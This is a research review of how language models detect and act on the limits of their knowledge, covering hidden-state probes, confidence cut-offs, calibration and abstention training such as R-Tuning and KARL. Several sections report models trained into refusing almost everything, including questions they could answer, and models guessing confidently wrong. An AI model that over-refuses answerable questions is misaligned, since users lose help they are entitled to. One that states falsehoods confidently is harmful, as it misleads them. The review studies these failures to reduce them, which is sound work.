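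Different cut-offs alone can produce 7% agreement, which looks like contradiction because two coin flips would agree half the time. Suppose two methods rank 100 questions in exactly the same order, but one accepts the top 97 and the other only the top 4. Both accept the top four questions and both reject the bottom three, so they agree on 7%.

Zhao and colleagues found that the standard procedure sometimes chose extreme cut-offs, as high as 0.98, which rejects almost everything, or as low as 0.01, which accepts almost everything. Replacing these with 0.5 made the verdicts based on stated confidence more stable by their main measure. Comparing how the methods rank the questions would show more clearly whether they detect the same thing.

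Small changes to the prompt also altered the verdicts. When Zhao and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the hidden-state classifier gave the same verdict as before on 81% of MMLU questions for Mistral, 86% for a Llama model and 61% for OLMo 2. When they added one simple solved example, agreement was 56%, 59% and 63%, respectively.

They blame the methods, reasoning that neither change affects what the model knows. This assumes that knowledge does not depend on wording. Under the definitions in the survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, a model can know a fact under one wording and fail under another, so a changed verdict may sometimes be right. The models' own answers were also unstable. Mistral gave the same answer before and after shuffling to only 69% of the questions that the classifier accepted both times.

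### Firmly held falsehoods

Some errors may be undetectable even with a well-designed probe. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors with no basis in what the model has learned from errors caused by a misleading association. For example, a misleading association might lead a model to wrongly give Chicago as the birthplace of a politician famous for a career there.

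Cheang and colleagues found that errors with no basis in a learned association had distinctive hidden states, which made them easy to detect. Standard detection methods failed on errors that were based on such an association, whose hidden states largely overlapped with those of correct answers. From this, they conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned, and are a much weaker sign of whether the answer is true. Mistakes about familiar subjects are therefore likely to be the hardest to catch, because the model has learned many associations with them.

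Orgad and colleagues' results fit this account. They trained probes to recognise different patterns of answers on TriviaQA. The probes had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for identifying those on which the model kept repeating the same wrong answer.

A high overall AUC can hide a probe's failure to detect firmly held falsehoods. Suppose a fifth of a model's errors are firmly held falsehoods, which the probe cannot distinguish from correct answers at all (an AUC of 0.5), and the probe detects the other errors with an AUC of 0.97. Its overall AUC is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.97, or about 0.88. A cut-off that accepts 90% of the correct answers also accepts 90% of the firmly held falsehoods.

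Improving the probe cannot remove the problem entirely, because a fact can change while the model stays the same. Suppose someone asks a model where Roku has its headquarters on the day before the company moved from Los Gatos to San Jose, and again on the day after. If the prompt and the parameters are the same, so are the hidden states, and any probe must give the answer "Los Gatos" the same score on both days, even though it was correct only on the first.

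The same reasoning applies to a falsehood that the training text always presents as true. A probe can at best learn that certain kinds of question are risky. For example, it might give lower scores to all questions about company headquarters, because some companies have moved. That would reduce errors on average, but it would also reject correct answers about companies that haven't moved.

Probes have a better chance with popular misconceptions, because the training text often also contains the correction. A model might then represent both the myth and the truth, and a probe could in principle detect the truth even if the model repeats the myth.

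### Controls for a probe study

The controls a study needs depend on its claim. A developer deciding when a model should abstain can use a probe that detects hard questions, as long as it predicts errors better than cheaper signals do. Showing that a model holds an answer it does not give requires much more. The main controls are:

- *Keep related examples together.* Kirin found that errors in how the data were divided had inflated earlier results, because examples made from the same source item appeared in both training and test data. For factual questions, the people and things in the two sets should differ as well.
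- *Compare answers to the same question.* This holds difficulty constant. In one of Kirin's tests on logic puzzles, token confidence and simple features of the question predicted success about as well as hidden states did. But when one answer to a question was right and another wrong, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, which difficulty cannot explain. That figure rests on only 73 pairs.
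- *Train a classifier on the text alone.* Kirin fine-tuned a language model to predict success from the same tokens that the probe had covered. It did about as well as the probe, so much of the signal was also in the visible text.
- *Use strong output baselines.* Researchers should check that the score reads the right token, fit its cut-off, and let it learn from the same labelled examples as the probe.
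- *Try a different model's hidden states.* Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted one model's correctness from another model's hidden states. In standard tests this worked about as well as using the model's own. They suggest that models tend to get the same questions right, so the most informative questions are those that one model answers correctly and the other does not.
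- *Make sure the answer has not already appeared.* Kirin's earlier test read the model's reasoning up to the line for the final answer. In one set of puzzles, 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one.
- *Check the labels and report errors by type.* Labels should depend on an answer's meaning, and the results should show separately how the probe scores repeated errors, outdated facts and facts that the model recalls only some of the time.
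- *Change the field and the wording.* The cut-off should stay fixed during this test, because a user with new questions will usually have no labels with which to choose another.

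## How confident should a model be before it answers?

How confident a model should be before it answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − c(1 − p)

This is better than the 0 points for abstaining when

p > c / (1 + c)

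In other words, the model should answer when the odds that it is right are better than c to 1. The table applies this rule to four penalties and shows the average score a model would get by answering when it is 70% sure.

| Penalty c | Cut-off | Expected score at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −2.0 |

A model that is 70% sure which case settled a point of contract law should name the case if a wrong citation loses as many points as a correct one gains, as in the AA-Omniscience index, but should abstain if a wrong citation loses three times as many.

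Abstaining may also be worth more than 0, for instance if it sends the user to a document that has the answer. If it is worth a points, the cut-off rises to (c + a)/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and half a point for abstaining, the model needs to be 75% sure instead of 50%.

### A rule from pattern recognition

The rule is older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. The system rejects an input when the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold, and no other rule rejects fewer inputs for the same error rate. *Learning with Rejection* credits Chow with the first study of the trade-off between errors and rejections. In its examples, a rejection might require an extra medical test or the transfer of a caller from an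 automated phone line to a person.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes Chow's model as rejecting an input when the expected loss from classifying it exceeds the loss from rejecting it. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of d, the system should answer when 1 − p < d. Setting d to 1/(1 + c) gives the rule above.

Chow assumed that the system has the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that his rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class. For a language model, the nearest equivalent would be a separate cut-off for each subject.

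### Stating the penalty in the test

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in the tests that developers use to compare models. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below an answer that contains factual errors.

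Some school exams already penalise wrong answers and tell students so. A single model can be best at every penalty if the test states the penalty, but not if the model has to guess how cautious to be. The paper recommends changing established tests, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench, because a few extra tests for hallucination would have little influence by comparison.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that instructions can change which model scores higher on accuracy. On the SimpleQA questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 16.0% of the time, wrong 20.8% of the time, and otherwise abstained. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini, was right 20.6% of the time and wrong 76.8% of the time. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and o4-mini's was 20.2%,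 which shows that o4-mini's original lead came from guessing more.

The main experiment tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors but lowered every model's accuracy. GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. With a stated penalty of 1 point per error, the safeguard improved all four models' scores, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question.

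The safeguard also helped when the researchers applied the same penalty without telling the models, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. It is therefore worth using whenever errors are penalised, even if the models don't know about the penalty. Telling the models about the penalty also helped on its own, because they adjusted how often they guessed. Without the safeguard, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models adjusted too little when the stated penalty was 3 or 9. Without the safeguard, all four then scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

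A model can also behave as though it has a confidence cut-off without being given one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o abstained more often on multiple-choice questions where its calibrated confidence was lower. Confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did.

Wei Xing argues in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that the proposal would spoil the experience of using a chatbot, because users want confident answers to everything. Xing adds that working out whether to answer takes more computing than guessing. But a test can set the penalty for wrong answers to 0, and a company can still build a product that always guesses. The objection about computing applies to the safeguard, which runs the model three times per question, but hardly to a probe. Xing's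 stronger argument is that companies have commercial reasons to prefer confident answers, since a better test does not oblige them to sell a cautious model.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that follows stated penalties perfectly may still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question. For example, inventing a meaning for an acronym usually does little harm, but inventing a weight limit for a lift could be dangerous.

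### Turning a score into a probability

The rule works only if p is close to the true probability of being right. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time. With a penalty of 3, it will give those answers and lose an average of 0.6 points on each. A model trained to follow a stated target may still miss it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that abstained more as the target rose, but with a target of 90%, only about 81% of its answers were correct.

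A probe's score is not a probability either, but held-out questions can convert it into one:

1. Draw a few hundred questions from the domain where the model will work, in the proportions that users ask them. None of them should have helped to train the probe.
2. Record the probe's score z for each question, have the model answer, and mark the answer right or wrong.
3. Fit the curve p = 1 / (1 + e^−(αz + β)), choosing the α and β that best predict which answers were right.
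4. Answer a new question if p is above c/(1 + c), which is the same as requiring αz + β > ln c.

For example, if α is 6 and β is −3, a raw score of 0.7 means a 77% chance of being right. The cut-offs for the probe's raw score are then 0.50, 0.68 and 0.87 for penalties of 1, 3 and 9.

The first step must not use an artificially balanced sample like the one Aijaz and colleagues used to measure AUC, because probabilities fitted to such a sample would be far too high in a field where the model knows a tenth of the facts. The second step uses right and wrong answers, not the labels "known" and "unknown", because a model sometimes answers correctly about a fact it does not reliably know.

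In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues applied this method to P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. They fitted the curve for Qwen3-14B, an open model, on 500 TriviaQA questions and tested it on 2,000 others with cut-offs of 0.65 and 0.85. Averaged over the two cut-offs, the system using raw P(True) answered 71.0% of the questions, and 35.7% of its answers were wrong. After calibration, it answered 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of its answers were wrong. Calibration raised its average score from below the score for always abstaining to slightly above it.

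Calibration left the order of the scores unchanged, so the AUC stayed at 0.779. With an AUC that low, the calibrated system answered only two of the 2,000 questions at the stricter cut-off. Terven and colleagues then trained a separate version of the model to judge the answers, which raised the AUC to 0.852. With that version, the system answered 30.9% of the questions and got 14.5% of those wrong. Even when calibration puts the cut-off in the right place, the number of questions the system can answer depends on how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

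Small models can be well calibrated. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models with 4 billion parameters could be calibrated about as well as the leading models of the time.

### Risk-coverage curves

Raising the cut-off reduces the number of questions a system answers and usually the share of its answers that are wrong. A *risk-coverage curve* plots these two quantities against each other:

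selective coverage = questions answered / all questions

selective risk = wrong answers / questions answered

Selective coverage, the share of questions a model answers, differs from coverage of a domain, the share of the domain's facts that the model knows. A model that answers every question about contract law has a selective coverage of 100% even if it knows only a tenth of the field. From here on, we call selective coverage the *answer rate*.

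Suppose a model ranks ten questions by confidence, and its answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong, right and wrong. Three of the possible cut-offs give these results:

| Questions answered | Answer rate | Risk | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 30% | 0% | 3 | 3 |
| First 6 | 60% | 17% | 4 | 2 |
| All 10 | 100% | 40% | 2 | −6 |

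The best score comes from answering six questions when the penalty is 1 and three when it is 3. At the higher penalty, a set of answers scores above zero as long as fewer than 25% are wrong. Answering all six meets that condition, because gains on the first three outweigh losses on the next three, but it scores lower than answering only the first three. A limit on average risk can therefore allow answers that the rule would reject individually.

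*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) shows that a model's confidence can be well calibrated without distinguishing its errors from its correct answers. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

They also simulated a well-calibrated model with a more typical AUC of 0.71, which was wrong 25% of the time when it answered everything. To cut its risk to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUC of 0.85, it had to withhold about 28% of them, and this share became negligible only at an AUC of about 0.95. One of Aijaz and colleagues' probes reached that level, but only when borderline facts were excluded. In a domain where a model is wrong much more than 25% of the time before abstaining, it would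 have to withhold an even larger share of its correct answers at the same AUC.

### What statistical guarantees promise

Risk measured on held-out questions is only an estimate, and the true risk could be higher. Statistical guarantees put an upper limit on the true risk, but they differ in exactly what they limit.

A selective-prediction guarantee limits the share of wrong answers among those the system gives, for example to below 5% with 95% confidence. In the simplest version, the researcher fixes a cut-off and then checks held-out answers that pass it. If all of them are right, 59 are enough, because a system with a true error rate of 5% or more would get 59 in a row right less than 5% of the time. More answers are needed if any are wrong, or if the researcher tries several cut-offs and keeps the best.

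*Conformal abstention* limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. One version takes n held-out questions and chooses the lowest cut-off that satisfies

(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

With 999 questions and a target of 5%, this allows up to 49 wrong answers. The chance that the system gives a wrong answer to the next question, averaged over possible samples, is at most 5%. Terven and colleagues point out that this chance differs from the error rate among the answers given. A system that answered only 60 of the 999 questions and got 49 of them wrong would satisfy the guarantee, even though 82% of its answers were wrong.

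Both guarantees assume that new questions come from the same source as the held-out ones. The conformal guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the held-out and new questions is equally likely. Questions from a different domain break this condition, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Terven and colleagues' method had no formal guarantee, but their results show how much worse a cut-off can perform when the questions change. They fitted the calibration on TriviaQA and used it unchanged on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. The share of wrong answers rose from 23.0% to 63.6% with calibrated P(True), and from 14.5% to 43.0% with the separately trained judge. Both systems would have scored better by declining every question. The true error rates are probably somewhat lower, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers on both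 sets.

Qwen3-14B was right less often on NQ-Open, and P(True) was also worse at ranking the model's answers, with an AUC of 0.648 instead of 0.779. A drop in accuracy can make a cut-off unreliable even if the ranking doesn't get worse.

### The same cut-off in two domains

Suppose a detector passes 85% of the questions a model knows the answer to and 15% of the questions it doesn't. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions in each of two domains. The scores assume that the model answers every question that passes, and gets the known ones right and the others wrong.

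| | 10% known | 80% known |
|---|---|---|
| Known questions that pass | 85 of 100 | 680 of 800 |
| Unknown questions that pass | 135 of 900 | 30 of 200 |
| Known, as a share of those that pass | 39% | 96% |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −320 | 590 |

The detector is equally good in both domains, but in the first most of the questions it passes are ones the model cannot answer. The general relationship is

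odds that a passed question is known = odds before the test × 85/15

Passing therefore multiplies the odds by about 5.7. The passed answers are worth giving as a group only if the model knows the answers to more than 15% of the questions with a penalty of 1, 35% with a penalty of 3 and 61% with a penalty of 9.

Even a small difference in coverage can change whether a model should answer. In Aijaz and colleagues' collection, Gemma-4-31B knew 12.9% of the facts in Arabic and 17.0% of the same facts in English. With this invented detector, the model would know 46% of the questions the detector passed in Arabic and 54% in English. With a penalty of 1, answering them would lose points in Arabic and gain points in English.

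A cut-off chosen in one domain therefore needs checking on labelled questions from the new domain before it is used there. Marking 100 of the answers that pass gives the share that are right to within about 10 percentage points, enough to detect a fall from 96% to 39%. If only the share of known questions has changed, adding ln(new odds / old odds) to β corrects the curve, where the odds are those of a question being known. For a drop from 80% known to 10% known, the correction is ln(1/36), or about −3.6. If the ranking has changed too, as it did on NQ-Open, the whole curve needs refitting.

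### Weakly known facts

Deciding whether to answer is hardest for weak facts, which Aijaz and colleagues define as those a model gets right between 25% and 75% of the time. These limits are the cut-offs for penalties of 1/3 and 3. The model should abstain on all weak facts if the penalty is 3 or more, and answer them all if it is below 1/3. For penalties in between, the decision depends on how often the model is right, which is hard to estimate from eight answers.

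*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how models move from answering to abstaining. It tested nine open models on 1,080 questions in four zones. Zone A covers well-known facts and zone B less familiar ones. Zone C contains real questions made harder, for instance by mentioning a plausible wrong answer. Zone D contains questions with no available answer, such as who painted a mural for the invented Alderport civic hall, so the model should abstain. The table gives the percentage of correct responses, counting abstention as correct only in zone D.

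| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61 | 37 | 40 | 92 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 53 | 29 | 47 | 94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46 | 31 | 18 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 51 | 29 | 40 | 11 |

Qwen3.5-9B abstained on 92% of the invented questions in zone D, but it seldom abstained on real questions that it could not answer. In zones A to C it gave 419 correct answers and 399 wrong ones, and abstained 49 times, so it abstained in only 11% of the cases where it did not give the correct answer. Its abstention rate differed much more between real and invented questions than between facts it knew and facts it did not.

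The models may have been reacting partly to the wording of the zone D questions. A simple classifier that used only words and letter sequences separated them from the other questions with an AUC of 0.98. The prompt also affected abstention. A shorter one raised Llama-3-8B's abstention rate in zone D from 11% to 73%, while its accuracy on the other zones fell only from 41% to 37%.

Meng and colleagues count every abstention in zones A to C as unnecessary, but they assigned the zones without testing what each model knew. Abstaining is often the right decision when a model does not know a fact. Their main measure is the share of correct responses across all zones, on which Qwen3.5-9B scored 57% and Qwen3-8B 47%. Qwen3-8B abstained on 36% of the answerable questions but gave far fewer wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, Qwen3-8B would score 39 points over the whole test and Qwen3.5-9B only 4.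 Qwen3-8B scores higher at any penalty above about 0.78.

The models in this test could not give a hedged answer, such as "probably Punta Gorda, but check". Suppose a plain answer earns 1 point if right and loses 3 if wrong, a hedged answer earns 0.6 if right and loses 0.6 if wrong, and abstaining scores 0. Hedging then has the highest expected score when the model is between 50% and about 86% sure. Below that range abstaining is better, and above it a plain answer is better. At 70%, the expected scores are −0.2 for a plain answer, 0 for abstaining and 0.24 for a hedged answer.

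These values depend on how readers treat hedged answers. If they take "probably" as a yes, a hedged error does as much harm as a plain one, and if they ignore every hedged answer, hedging is no better than abstaining. The hedge must also vary with the model's confidence, because a warning on every answer doesn't help readers decide which ones to check.

Yona and colleagues argue that hedging avoids much of the loss from abstaining, because the reader still gets the correct answers that a strict cut-off would withhold. They propose using the word "hallucination" only for errors that a model states confidently. This definition lowers the count of hallucinations without removing any false statements, so it helps only if readers take the hedges into account.

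One proposal is that a model should sound confident if it would give the same answer again, and uncertain if it would probably give a conflicting one. This works for facts the model knows weakly, since its answers about them often vary, but not for falsehoods it repeats every time. Repeatability is also different from the probability of being right, so it still has to be calibrated on held-out questions before the answer-or-abstain rule can be applied to it.

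A model can also express uncertainty by giving a less specific answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of Adam Kalai's birthday, which a model guessed wrong three times. Giving a particular date with a probability of 1/365 would be accurate but odd. A model that has learned only the season could answer "sometime in autumn", which would be true and may be all the user needs.

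## Does a model abstain where its knowledge ends?

Models often answer questions even when their hidden states indicate that they don't know the answer. Aijaz and colleagues searched models' answers about unknown facts for phrases such as "I don't know". The table gives the percentage of unknown facts on which each model hedged, meaning that at least one of its eight answers contained such a phrase.

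| Model | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 70.1 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5 | 5.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.7 | 0.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B hedged on about half of the facts it didn't know in Arabic, but only a twentieth in English. Its hidden states still indicate whether it knows a fact in English. The probe for this model had an AUC of 0.953 on an evenly split set of Arabic and English questions, and a probe that was no better than chance in English could not have scored above 0.875.

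These figures make the models look more cautious than they are, because they count a fact as hedged if even one of eight answers hedges. Llama may have hedged in as few as 6.4% of its Arabic answers about unknown facts, but that is still above the English maximum of 5.0%, so it did hedge more often in Arabic. How much more is less certain, because the researchers detected hedges with a list of 13 phrases that may cover Arabic better than English.

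Not every model is more cautious in Arabic. In the *Jais 3* comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 abstained more often in English.

### Naming a birthplace for an invented person

A speaker who doesn't know exactly where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born can still say "somewhere in Australia". *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tested whether models fall back on vaguer statements like this. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs but assert only what they have grounds for.

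The study used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training text. It took 4,492 facts about people, companies and products, and made a second version of each by replacing the real name with an invented one from a similar background. In the samples checked, a typical invented name appeared at most twice in the training text, while a typical real one appeared between about 100 and 2,000 times.

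For models with more than 2 billion parameters, a probe on the last token of a person's name distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUC above 0.9. A second probe, on the token just before the completion, could predict whether the model was about to write something specific or general. Yet in the two models whose completions were examined, the completions were overwhelmingly specific for both real and invented people.

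Srinivas and colleagues then compared the probabilities that models gave to a wrong specific answer and to a safe phrase such as "his hometown". The safe phrase was more probable in the smaller models, and the wrong answer was more probable in the larger ones. Specific answers became more probable relative to safe phrases when the prompt included more information about the person.

The Pythia models were not trained as assistants, so they were never taught to decline to answer. They continue text as its writers would, and writers usually follow "was born in" with a place. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training on text can produce a signal of unfamiliarity without making the model abstain, but it doesn't show how an assistant would behave.

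### Refusal by default

Researchers traced how assistant training connects such a signal to refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. When they had the model continue a sentence about the sport played by Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it wrote "pickleball". When they asked it, in its role as an assistant, which sport he played, it replied that it was sorry but could find no record of such a person.

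The researchers explain the difference using *features*, patterns of internal activity that each correspond to a recognisable idea:

1. The format of a conversation with an assistant activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question is. Refusal is therefore the default.
2. An unfamiliar name activates other features that strengthen the refusal.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball".

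When the researchers artificially activated the "known entity" features for Michael Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random.

A model can also give a false answer without interference when it recognises a name but lacks the fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. The "known entity" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model eventually declined to answer. Recognising a name is a poor guide to knowing a particular fact. In Li's tests, models gave the names of widely covered institutions correctly far more often than their founding years.

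This account covers only part of the mechanism. The researchers studied a handful of prompts and had to change the features by large amounts to affect the answers. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had earlier found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that approximates a hidden state as the sum of a few directions chosen from a large collection. For each direction, they calculated

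separation = share of unknown entities that activate it − share of known entities that activate it

An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. The best directions distinguished known from unknown basketball players, films, cities and songs. One that responded to unknown entities also responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

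They then *steered* the models by adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state while the model read the question:

new hidden state = old hidden state + α × direction

Adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

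The added amount was about twice as large as the hidden state, which could disturb a model in many ways. Removing the "unknown" direction from Gemma 2 2B's parameters greatly reduced its refusals, which is better evidence. Ferrando and colleagues had found these directions in the version of the model without assistant training, so the training probably gave an existing signal a new use.

### Fine-tuning can teach guessing or silence

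*Fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can weaken a model's tendency to abstain. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, who introduced the SliCK categories in 2024, found that fine-tuning on facts a model doesn't already know makes it more likely to hallucinate. This is probably because such examples train the model to give a specific answer whether or not it has stored one.

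Results in *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. The study fine-tuned two models on the reference answers to 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. Before fine-tuning, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, abstained on 32.5% of the test questions when the prompt invited it to, and afterwards it never abstained. Its correct answers rose from 23.0% to 30.1%, and its wrong answers from 44.5% to 69.9%. The training questions included facts the model already knew, so this doesn't isolate the effect of training on unknown ones.

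*R-Tuning*, which Hanning Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to teach the opposite lesson. Developers usually ask a model a set of questions, change the reference answer to "I don't know" for each one it gets wrong, and fine-tune it on the result. In Gao and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, this reduced Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers from 55.3% to 18.4%, but also reduced its correct answers from 38.7% to 24.8%.

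The damage was much worse on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Before R-Tuning, the model answered 81.7% correctly. Afterwards, it answered 10.3% correctly and 1.9% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. So on at least 69.5% of all the questions, it abstained after previously answering correctly. The training questions were not multiple-choice, so the model may have learned to refuse anything that looked unfamiliar.

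### Rewards for abstaining

In reinforcement learning, a model tries several responses, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. An obvious reward scheme gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Gao and colleagues found that this scheme can quickly teach a model to refuse everything.

The method compares each response's reward with the average reward for the same question. If a model tries a question eight times, answering wrongly five times and abstaining three times, the average reward is −0.625. Abstaining earns more than that, so the model learns to abstain more. Early in training, questions that produce only wrong answers and abstentions are much more common than questions that produce both abstentions and correct answers, so abstention spreads to questions the model could have learned to answer. In one run the abstention rate reached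 100%, and learning stopped because every response earned the same reward.

KARL, Gao and colleagues' method, bases the reward on whether any of the model's attempts at a question is correct. If at least one is, correct answers earn 1 point, while wrong answers and abstentions lose 1. If none is correct, abstaining earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1. In the first stage, training rewards only correct answers on half the questions, which gives the model time to improve its recall. The second stage uses the KARL reward for every question.

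The table compares these methods for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. The last two columns give the score per 100 questions when a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1 or 3.

| Training | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a prompt that allows abstention | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | −16.6 | −127.2 |
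| R-Tuning | 24.8 | 56.8 | 18.4 | 6.4 | −30.4 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 | −7.4 |

Compared with the untrained model, KARL cut wrong answers by 38.6 percentage points and raised correct ones by 4.0. Gao and colleagues conclude that it reduces hallucination without sacrificing accuracy, which is true against that baseline. But rewarding only correct answers produced 56.3% correct answers from the same starting model, so learning to abstain left accuracy 13.6 points lower than training could have made it.

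The best method depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. KARL scores higher than the fixed rewards when a wrong answer loses 1 point, but lower when it loses more than 1.5. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, the fixed rewards do better even at a penalty of 1 point, scoring 6.8 points per 100 questions against KARL's 2.1, although the model trained with them abstained on 83% of the questions.

KARL is also a poor fit for facts a model knows weakly. If even one attempt is correct, abstaining earns the same reward as a wrong answer, so the reward encourages guessing even on a fact the model gets right one time in eight. A user who is harmed more by a wrong answer than by an abstention would want the model to abstain on such a fact.

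### Borderline questions as training examples

A method that labels each question as known or unknown from a single answer will mislabel some questions. A lucky guess makes an unknown fact look known, and a badly formatted answer makes a known fact look unknown. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, try to remove such examples before fine-tuning.

They train a linear probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and use it to score the remaining training questions. A score is positive if the probe predicts that the model knows the answer and negative if not. Dividing the size of the score by the length of the probe's weight vector gives the question's distance from the boundary between the two groups. They keep only the 25% of questions farthest from the boundary, then train the model to give the reference answer to those on the known side and to say "I don't know" to the others.

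An and colleagues used two *F1 scores*, each combining two proportions into a number from 0 to 100. The answering score falls when the model gives wrong answers or refuses questions it could originally answer. The abstaining score falls when the model answers questions it originally got wrong or refuses those it got right. On Natural Questions, Llama-3-8B had an answering score of 54.0 with the method and 47.0 with R-Tuning. The abstaining scores were almost the same, at 78.4 and 78.1.

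With the probe's labels and no questions dropped, the answering score was 51.6. About two-thirds of the improvement over R-Tuning therefore came from replacing the labels, and the rest came from dropping borderline questions.

F1 scores also make it hard to see how often a model refused questions it knew the answer to, because the answering score combines these refusals with wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) proposes a measure with separate scores for restraint and for the calibration of the answers a model gives.

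The filter may keep some of the most harmful examples. A probe often scores a firmly held falsehood like a known fact, so a question about it could fall far from the line on the known side and pass the filter. The model would then train on the correct answer, which it doesn't hold, and Gekhman and colleagues found that such examples encourage hallucination.

### Judging a model by what it has read

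The methods above take a model's own failures as evidence of what it doesn't know. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, use the model's training text instead. They searched Pythia's training text for documents that answer TriviaQA questions, and had another model judge whether each document was sufficient. A question is *answerable* if they found a sufficient document. Otherwise, Pythia should say that it doesn't know.

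An earlier approach called a question unanswerable unless the model got it right every time. Kusuma and colleagues found that 94.7% of the questions this rule called unanswerable were answerable from the training text, but that is also the percentage of answerable questions in their whole test set. Whether a question fails the rule therefore seems almost unrelated to whether the training text contained the fact.

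With the new labels, R-Tuning barely taught the model to abstain. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia answered 41.2% of the answerable questions correctly, and 39.1% of all the answers it gave were correct. These figures imply that it refused only about 10 of the 11,266 test questions, compared with about 220 before training. This is probably because 95% of the training questions were answerable, so the model learned to say it was sure nearly every time. Gao and colleagues' version of R-Tuning, which used labels based on the model's own answers, made models refuse far too much.

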